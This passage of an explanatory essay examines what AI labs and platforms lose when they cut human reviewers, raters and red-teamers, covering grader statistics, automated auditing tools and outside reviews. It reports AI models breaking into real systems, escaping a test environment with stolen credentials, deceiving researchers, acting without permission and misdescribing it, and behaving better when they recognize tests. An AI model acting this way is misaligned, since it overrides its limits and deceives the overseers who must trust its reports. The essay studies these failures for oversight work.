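The advantage ranges from trivial to enormous, depending on how long reviewers' knowledge lasts. The ambulance rate seems the most relevant, though David and Brachet studied crews who kept working, not crews on leave. The suspended team would also have advantages that the model omits, because its members already have accounts, security clearance and colleagues they know, and the company doesn't have to recruit them.

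Suspended capacity probably returns faster than dismissed capacity, mainly because the company can skip recruitment and most of the training. The stronger claim that dismissed capacity takes many times longer to recover is harder to defend, because it rests on two recoveries during the same pandemic and two dismissals that the companies made little effort to reverse.

### Skill loss among those who stay

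Keeping some experienced staff only helps if they keep their skills. Reviewers who spend their days confirming software's decisions may get worse at judging cases without it, and a company would need these same people to train its recruits.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland who performed colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths that could turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

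The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true size of the drop is uncertain.

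The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully when it was off. But the study wasn't randomized, and the patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. The centers were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, and hurried doctors may miss more. Even with AI, doctors found growths in only 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier rate without it. AI normally helps doctors find more growths, so something besides lost skill had probably changed.

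Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. If the effect is real, it may be more a change of habit than a loss of ability, and doctors might then recover quickly after practising without the AI. A study could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, then testing all of them without it.

Content reviewers do a different task from the doctors. Software may suggest the answer to them, as the AI did for the doctors, but it also selects which cases they see. If it handles all the obvious violations, reviewers get less practice on those but more on difficult cases, which could make them better at the work that remains. If it sends them only posts it has flagged, they may get out of practice at noticing violations it missed.

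Ambulance companies have a similar problem with paramedics who go a long time without an emergency. David and Brachet suggest refresher training and schedules that avoid long periods of inactivity. A platform could similarly give reviewers regular practice on cases with the software's recommendation removed, including posts the software had left up. If it had given the same reviewers a similar test before introducing the software, it could also tell whether they were getting worse.

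## What AI labs lose when they use fewer human raters

Human raters judge a chatbot's answers much as reviewers judge posts, but their judgments also shape the chatbot. AI labs now give much of this work to AI models called automated graders. A lab with a good grader needs far fewer human ratings, and statistical theory gives a fairly precise estimate of how many.

### How ratings enter a model

In the best-known kind of rating, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a program that can score any answer. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers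 that score highly. The reward model may score millions of answers that nobody reads, and any habit the raters had, such as favoring long answers, affects all of those scores.

Other raters write rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows a writer it calls Katya, who joined several hundred people on one such project. They made up questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Engineers can test code by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics instead. A grader can use each rubric to score any number of answers.

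Raters also check answers for errors and rule violations. Annotators at Covalen, Meta's Irish contractor, checked the output of Meta's AI models against the company's safety rules, according to WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’: Hundreds of Workers Training Meta’s AI Could Be Laid Off*.

People also write and grade evaluation sets, the questions a lab keeps out of training to measure the finished model. For example, 47 business experts wrote 413 questions about decisions that European executives face for *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), then spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers.

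A bad rating in training makes the model slightly worse, and the lab misjudges how good the model is when evaluation ratings are wrong. If a lab uses the same grader for both, the model learns to give answers that grader prefers, including wrong ones, and the grader then counts those wrong answers as successes in the evaluation.

### What automated graders do and how labs check them

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the two basic methods, in which a grader either chooses between two answers, as a rater would, or scores one answer by itself. Comparing answers reveals smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 4,950 for 100.

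Once AI graders agreed with people well enough on open-ended tasks, developers used them for more tasks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists comparing models, supplying scores for training, and filtering AI-written training data. Some labs use a general model as the grader, while others train a specialized one. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, note that specialized graders can be smaller, more accurate and less prone to common biases.

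To check a grader, a lab has people label a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compares the two sets of labels. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) shows how easily this comparison can mislead. The researchers had validated a grader on older models and wanted to know whether it still worked on five newer ones. They chose 105 answers before seeing any of the grader's output and labelled the answers themselves. The grader matched their labels on whether an answer described something faithfully in 102 cases. But it had labelled every answer faithful, so it missed all three unfaithful ones.

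A grader that gives every answer the same label can agree with people 97% of the time and still detect nothing. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and is zero for such a grader.

An AI grader can give the same verdict each time and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small graders whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

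### Which raters companies have cut

The table lists the main cuts to rating work since mid-2025.

| Company | Jobs | Who did them | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale AI, July 2025** | About 200 employees and 500 contractors | Staff of a firm that sells labelled data | Partly to rival firms |
| **GlobalLogic, for Google, August 2025** | More than 200 | Raters of Gemini and AI Overviews | Unclear; some workers suspected automation |
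| **xAI, September 2025** | At least 500 | Generalist "AI tutors" | xAI advertised for specialists |
| **Covalen, for Meta, April 2026** | About 500 annotators at risk | Checkers of AI output | Unclear |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest case of a lab replacing generalists with specialists. It emailed the tutors on the evening of 12 September and cut off their access to its systems, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The annotation team shrank from about 1,500 people to 1,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

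xAI promised to expand its team of specialists tenfold, but without a starting figure outsiders can't tell whether it did. In early 2026 it was recruiting accountants, scientists and even comedians. By June it had paused that hiring too, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported. Days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team with "hundreds of experts". If those experts make up most of the team, xAI now has fewer raters than it kept in 2025.

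The Google cut was different because many of those laid off were specialists. In 2023, Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, according to Goreja's summary of WIRED's reporting for Business Standard. The layoffs happened in August 2025 and became public in September. Some of the raters feared they had trained their own replacements. But they were also in a dispute over working conditions, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, so automation is only one possible reason for the layoffs.

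Scale AI's cut is even weaker evidence. Its interim chief executive said the firm had expanded its generative AI work "too quickly" and built up too much bureaucracy (Goldman, 2025). Scale had also reportedly been losing customers since Meta invested $14.3 billion in it (Jackson, 2025, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*). Some of that business went to competitors such as Mercor, Business Insider reported, so other people probably took over much of the labelling.

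Elsewhere, human rating is a large business. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) obtained for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Nobody appears to have counted raters across the industry, so the total may well have grown while these particular teams shrank.

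Switching to specialists can improve grading in tax law or physics, but an accountant has no particular advantage in judging whether a chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone. Raters on Katya's second project made those judgments about real conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English.

Labs may also lose experience even when the number of raters stays the same. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined and ended within the week. Raters who change projects that quickly have little time to learn what a lab considers a good answer.

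None of these companies seems to have published measurements of its models from before and after a cut. The loss depends on how much of the raters' work a grader can do, which is partly a statistical question.

### How many human labels a grader can save

Suppose a grader scores 100,000 of a model's answers and fails 8% of them. People then judge a random 1,000 of those answers and fail 9.5%, while the grader failed 8.2% of the same 1,000. The grader is too lenient by about 1.3 percentage points, so the lab adds 1.3 to 8 and estimates a failure rate of 9.3%.

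This method is called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is the grader's average on many items plus the average human-minus-grader difference on a small sample. It is unbiased however bad the grader is, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random. With N answers scored by the grader and n by people, its variance is

Var(grader)/N + Var(human − grader)/n

Grading is cheap, so a lab can make N large enough to ignore the first term. The second term depends on how often the grader and the people disagree. With human labels alone, the variance would be Var(human)/n, so the grader helps only if the differences between its labels and the human labels vary less than the human labels do.

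If the model fails half the time, each human label has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the grader agrees with people on 90% of answers and errs equally in both directions, the difference between its label and the human label has a variance of 0.1. The lab then needs 0.1/0.25 = 40% as many human labels for the same precision, or 400 instead of 1,000.

If the model fails 1% of the time, the variance of a human label is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. This simple estimator then reduces the number of human labels needed only if the grader's verdict differs from the human label on less than about 1% of answers. A grader that passes every answer differs on exactly 1%, so using it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

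A lab can also give the grader less weight when it is unreliable. If the lab chooses the weight well, the weighted version never needs more human labels than using people alone. The table shows how many human labels each version needs to be as precise as 1,000 human labels with no grader.

| Failure rate | Grader | Simple version | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | Right on 90% of good and of bad answers | 400 | 360 |
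| **1%** | Catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 10% of good answers | About 9,100 | 930 |
| **1%** | Catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers | 200 | 190 |
| **1%** | Passes everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first two graders are equally accurate, but the second is nearly useless because its false alarms outnumber the real failures by about ten to one. Labs that test for dangerous behaviour are usually looking for rare failures, so 90% overall agreement is little evidence that a grader will be useful to them.

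The third grader is excellent, but the lab has to establish that before relying on it. With 200 human labels, the lab has a two-in-three chance of seeing no disagreement, in which case it couldn't distinguish this grader from a perfect one. It would need about 300 labels with no disagreements to be 95% sure that the grader disagrees with people on less than 1% of answers. Even 1,000 random labels would include only about ten failures, which is very few for estimating how many the grader misses.

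### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader no more accurate than the model it judges cannot cut the number of reference labels needed by more than half, however much grading it does.

For instance, suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the grader also judges 950 correctly. If 25 of the grader's 50 mistakes are missed failures and 25 are false alarms, using the best weight reduces the number of human labels needed from 1,000 to about 780. If the grader instead catches every failure and all 50 mistakes are false alarms, the number falls to about 530. The simple version saves no labels in either case.

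The proof has several assumptions:

- Each answer gets a yes-or-no score.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, and the lab doesn't model which kinds of question the grader gets wrong.
- The grader is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model is.

The last assumption matters most. It fails in the first and third rows of the table, where the grader is more accurate than the model and the savings exceed a factor of two. If a grader makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten.

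This can happen when an answer is easier to check than to produce, when a lab has enough data to train a specialized grader, or when a strong model grades a weak one. A lab testing its best model has no stronger model to grade it with, so it is more likely to run into the limit.

Dorner and colleagues also tested real AI graders on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. The possible reduction in human labels stayed below a factor of two except when the best models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Those graders are long out of date, but the theorem still holds, and it applies equally to poorly instructed human raters, whose labels also need correcting against better ones. Replacing many careless generalists with a few careful experts can therefore improve a lab's measurements.

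High agreement with people isn't enough for ranking models, either. A grader that agrees with people on 95% of answers could overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5. Those errors could reverse any true gap smaller than 10 points, and competing models often differ by only a point or two.

Some methods need fewer human labels because they make stronger assumptions. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), the lab sets limits on how bad the grader can be, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses no human labels and instead compares several graders. This works only if the graders' errors are independent after the method accounts for factors such as item difficulty. The paper favors human labels when independence is doubtful and a lab can get them.

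### How well graders agree with experts

AI graders have done well in several recent measurements. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled a sample of decisions by two AI graders without seeing the graders' labels. The graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) compared two AI graders with two human raters and got a similar result. One of its AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. If graders tend to refuse to score dangerous responses, a lab needs people to score the cases it most wants to measure.

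An automated grader that matches one human rater may still be less accurate than a panel. Five people make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in a majority vote, but running one grader five times mostly repeats its mistakes.

AI graders agree with human raters less often in less controlled settings. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. Early tests of AI graders reported over 80% agreement, but they used different data, and many preferences between two decent answers are a matter of taste.

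The most detailed comparison with experts comes from medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians judged pairs of answers that four AI systems gave to real questions from doctors. Three of the systems, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about how the other three ranked.

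On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, Gemini's rankings averaged 0.47 against the physicians', Claude's 0.27 and GPT-5.5's −0.20. These figures are rough, since each averages five rankings of only four systems, and swapping two neighbours changes a ranking's score by a third of a point. The physicians also rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so the order of those two means little. (OpenEvidence, the company whose tool won, sent out the surveys, though that has less bearing on how the AI judges compared with the doctors.)

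### Graders that favour their own answers or share their mistakes

GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much higher than the physicians did, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness. This looks like self-preference, a bias that researchers have found in many graders, but it may instead reflect a preference for short answers. GPT-5.5's answers were the shorter of the pair 83% of the time, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the grader, so using a grader from another company may not remove it.

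Shared mistakes are harder to detect than favouritism. If a false claim is common on the internet, a model may repeat it and a grader trained on much the same text may confirm it. Suppose three graders each miss 20% of a model's errors. If they err independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of the errors. If they have learned the same falsehoods, all three could miss up to 20%, and their agreement would make the lab more confident in the wrong answers.

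In the medical study, a jury of several models did no better than its members, and its rankings' agreement with the physicians' averaged −0.07. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small graders from different families agreed with human raters more than one large grader did. Panels evidently help in some settings, but a lab can only find out whether they help in its own by comparing their judgments with those of people.

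### The weaknesses of human raters

Human raters often disagree. In the medical study, two physicians judging the same pair of answers agreed about 75% of the time. The business experts in *EuroExec* spent around five hours on each set of six answers, yet two experts' rankings correlated at only 0.34 to 0.43. The experts agreed most when marking answers against a checklist, so some of the disagreement probably came from vague instructions.

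Tired or resentful raters do worse. Ten people who rated Google's AI told The Guardian that their deadlines kept getting tighter. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, describes time pressure, poor training and unclear measures of performance. One contractor who had trained models for several companies described to Cox either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

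Random ratings do the most damage when failures are rare. If a model fails 1% of the time and 5% of the yes-or-no labels are coin flips, the lab will measure a failure rate of about 3.5%, more than three times the true rate.

Some raters use AI to do their work. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that colleagues often lose their jobs for this, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor says it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches. The contractors were anonymous, and nobody knows how many cases go undetected. If raters copy their verdicts from a model that shares the grader's mistakes, the human and automated labels will agree more often than they should, and prediction-powered inference will correct for only part of the grader's error.

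Experts' answers can also be wrong. Suppose a model solves 49 of 50 hard physics problems, but the experts' own solutions to three of those 49 contain mistakes. Grading the model against those solutions would make its failure rate appear to be 8% instead of 2%. When a model is this accurate in a field, reviewers should recheck both the expert's answer and the model's when they disagree.

### Which ratings a lab can drop

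A lab can safely drop most of the ratings it collects in bulk. Software can test code, and an automated grader that has passed a recent check can choose between ordinary chat answers or apply a rubric thousands of times. Better planning also saves work, even without automation. Arnal and colleagues calculated that 150 of their 413 questions would have been enough to rank the six models, saving more than 2,500 hours of expert grading.

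The human ratings to keep are those of a random sample of answers, made by careful people who don't know the automated grader's verdict. The sample has to include answers the grader passed, since those contain the failures it missed. The lab needs a fresh sample for each new model, because a grader that worked on the last model may miss the new one's mistakes.

Measuring failure rates takes fewer people than the layoffs might suggest. To measure a failure rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, a lab needs about 1,500 human labels, which take roughly 125 hours at five minutes each. Testing six models a year for 20 kinds of failure would take 15,000 hours, the work of eight or nine full-time raters. If three people judged each answer, the lab would need about 26. A lab could dismiss hundreds of raters and still measure failure rates well, provided it kept the right few dozen and gave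 them enough time.

Random sampling becomes impractical for much rarer failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, the same relative precision takes about 150,000 labels for each kind of failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that first searches, without using labels, for conditions that make a failure more common, then uses 1,024 labels under those conditions to estimate the original, rare rate. In its tests, direct sampling with the same number of labels usually found no failures. But the harder tests used code, where a program can check whether an answer fails. For failures that need human judgment, people would still have to supply the labels, and someone has to think of the failure before the search can begin.

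## What AI labs lose when they use fewer human red-teamers

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave before its users do, so their job is to think of failures that no one has seen yet. AI labs now give much of this work to other AI models. No major lab appears to have dismissed its red-teamers in large numbers, so the evidence about what labs lose comes mostly from how people and software divide the work and from a few well-documented failures.

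### From a worry to a changed release

Suppose a lab is about to release a model that can do office work by itself, and a red-teamer worries that the model will hide its mistakes. The red-teamer invents a company, gives the model the company's accounts and makes one of the model's tools fail halfway through the job. Then the red-teamer repeats the test many times with different companies and faults.

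Most of the model's reports mention the fault. One report describes a check of the accounts that, according to the log, never happened. It reads well, and a tester looking for dangerous answers would pass it, so someone has to recognize that it matters. To judge how serious it is, someone then has to find out whether the model misread the log or lied, and how often it does this, which could be in one job out of five or one out of 500. Finally, someone has to persuade the people in charge of the release to retrain, restrict or delay the model.

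Red-teaming has five steps: choosing which harms to look for, probing the model, recognizing when an odd output matters, judging how serious it is, and getting the release changed. A lab can automate one of these steps almost completely and still depend on people for the rest.

### What Petri automates

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of the probing. A person writes a seed instruction that describes a situation and what to look for. An AI model called the auditor then plays the user, simulates any tools and holds a long conversation with the model under test. Other models score the transcript for traits such as deception. Anthropic says researchers can test an idea with only minutes of hands-on effort.

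Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a typical run. Two AI auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each worked through 181 seed instructions, which produced 362 conversations for each model under test. Three AI graders from different companies scored every conversation. A person who needed half an hour for each conversation would take about a month to test one model.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit evaluator. Petri also appears in Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested its new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, two models acted as auditors and three as graders, according to *Petri*, a set of notes on the tool.

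People still do much of the work before and after these conversations. The Petri team spent most of its seed-writing time thinking up behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. Team members then read the transcripts and rewrote any seeds that had led the auditor to do something implausible.

Reading transcripts also kept the team from misunderstanding its own scores. After it made the scenarios more realistic, several models became less likely to take drastic action that nobody had requested. The transcripts suggested that some models had simply missed the temptation to act, which was now surrounded by ordinary material, so the change was not necessarily an improvement. xAI's Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users, and researchers who read the transcripts found that it kept acting without permission and then misdescribing what it had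 done.

That work dates from January 2026, and today's models could probably find such patterns if someone asked them to explain a surprising score. Software is also starting to do other steps. Tests take a long time to write and soon go out of date, so Anthropic built a companion tool, Bloom, to generate them faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

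| Step | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing what to fear** | Turns a chosen behaviour into many tests | Decide which behaviours to look for |
| **Probing** | Holds hundreds of conversations with each model | Correct unrealistic scenarios |
| **Recognizing an odd output** | Scores every transcript for set traits | Read transcripts behind surprising scores |
| **Judging severity** | Reviews and comments on assessments | Decide how much risk is acceptable |
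| **Changing the release** | Supplies evidence | Retrain, restrict or delay the model |

### People and automated testers on the same targets

Automated testers do very well when the goal is clear. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand often finished about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

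Only 5.2% of the participants, about 87 people, used automation. They chose to use it, and people who can automate an attack may be better testers anyway, so part of the gap may reflect skill. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, a security firm. But AI models have improved so much since 2025 that the advantage of automation has probably grown.

The challenges had preset goals, so the study compares people and software only at probing. It can't show which is better at deciding what risks to test for or at noticing failures nobody was looking for.

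People and software also find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that people often miss effective inputs that look unnatural, while automated systems miss some strategies that people have discovered. Those human strategies tend to work on many models, and once a person has found one, software can try it on every later model. A lab may therefore gain more from a few inventive testers than from a large team repeating known attacks.

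Human testing also covers only a small part of the possible inputs and is hard to reproduce, according to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). A lab that relies on it may therefore struggle to tell whether its next model is any better. The paper's automated system kept finding new vulnerabilities after the methods it was compared with had stopped. But its detector was right only 89% of the time, and any automated search can miss a new kind of failure that its detector doesn't recognize.

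A lab deciding whether to keep its human testers should count the failures that only they find. Suppose software finds 70 serious failures in a model and human testers find 30, including 20 that the software also found. The testers found less than half as many as the software, but without them the lab would know of 70 failures instead of 80.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures nobody found. Software found 20 of the 30 failures that people found, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all failures, its 70 finds imply a total of about 105. People and software together found 80, so about 25 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that people and software search independently, and if both tend to find the easy failures, the true total is higher. A lab that dismisses its human testers loses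 this estimate as well as the ten failures that only people found.

### Break-ins that an automated search missed

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases so that it could disclose them quickly. The search found three break-ins, which Anthropic announced on 30 July, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth break-in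 from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. At five minutes per transcript, reviewing 9.2 million would take one person about 440 working years, which is too much work for a human team to do in practice. But Anthropic widened the search only after its staff found by chance the gap in its earlier search.

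It was also hard to judge how serious the break-ins were. The critic Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress to blame the configuration error rather than the models' goals, a position it later retreated from. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the complaint and the reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

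Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames security failures and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already caught both faults in testing and described them in system cards, but had not managed to remove them. Hiring more red-teamers would not by itself have removed them.

### What is known about staff and testing time

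OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't appear to publish how many red-teamers they employ, so outsiders can't tell whether automation has reduced the number. Outsiders know more about how much time testers get.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its latest models. GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI said its process had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. Automated tests may well make probing more efficient, but they give people little extra time to think of the right test.

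Outside testers still work to short deadlines. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

Besides time, testers need tasks that are hard enough. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did too well for the tasks to establish the upper limit of its abilities. METR needed harder tasks, which someone has to write and check before testing starts.

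OpenAI has also reorganized its safety staff several times. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If so, each of these risks has a named person in charge, unlike many of Twitter's safeguards after its sale. A split might still make it harder to spot dangers that involve more than one of these areas.

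TNW lists three other OpenAI safety teams that closed between May 2024 and February 2026: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Two closed after their leaders left. OpenAI may have lost expertise as a result, but the closures don't show how many people test its models, and there is no sign that automation caused them.

CNN reported that several people had left xAI's already small safety team in the weeks before January 2026, when Grok caused a scandal by producing sexualized images of real people. CNN's sources also said that Elon Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. The departures may have weakened the team's ability to object, but an owner who wants fewer restrictions can also overrule a fully staffed team. The danger was also easy to foresee, so a shortage of imaginative red-teamers is unlikely to explain the failure.

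In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he was fired for how he did it.

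Neither side described the dismissals as a way to save money or replace people with software, but they could still affect oversight. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the remaining staff may notice as many problems as before but report fewer of them to managers or outside evaluators. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell which account is right.

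### What outside reviewers found

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a few skilled people can add to a lab's own testing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers don't want). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

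Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic also shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The two reviews cover different dangers, but models' limited ability becomes a weaker reason for confidence as they improve.

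METR also reported in October that some of OpenAI's training runs had gone unmonitored.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and did more than it was asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so stopping the release probably had a commercial cost.

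*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can still stop a release, even at a lab that has shortened its testing and reorganized its safety staff. It is weaker evidence about whether human red-teamers are necessary, because the researchers may have been testing the model by hand or reading the results of automated tests, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published which. People made the final decision in either case.

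One stopped release also can't show how many faults the tests miss. To estimate that, OpenAI would need to plant known faults in test models and count how many its testers find, as quality teams do when they add cases with known answers to a moderation queue.

### Where the platform comparison holds

Red-teaming, like the platforms' review work, depends on unwritten judgment. Anthropic's published guide to writing seeds advises people to brainstorm broadly, but a newcomer still has to learn which ideas are worth testing. Language models can already produce long lists of possible dangers, so a lab that cuts its red-teamers is more likely to run short of people who can pick the important ones than of ideas.

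Safeguards that no one checks are a danger at labs too. Claude's break-ins were possible because tests that should have been cut off from the internet were connected to it. A script that tried to reach a harmless outside address before each test would have exposed the error, provided someone was responsible for reading the result. It isn't public who, if anyone, had that job at Anthropic or its partner.

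AI labs can also take just as long to detect a problem. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, while Twitter's broken image filter went unrepaired for at least ten weeks. Both discoveries were partly accidental and involved outside researchers.

Labs have some advantages over platforms. They can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, and they can search stored transcripts for a failure they have just learned about. They can also withhold a faulty model from the public, whereas a platform has to moderate posts as people publish them. But a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

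### Where testing a model is harder than moderating posts

Unlike a post reviewed by a moderator, a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The measured misbehaviour rate will be 0.4%. If its successor also misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, and running more tests doesn't correct the error.

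Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, but how much this affects the results is unknown. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less and more often wrote that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognizing tests, or both.

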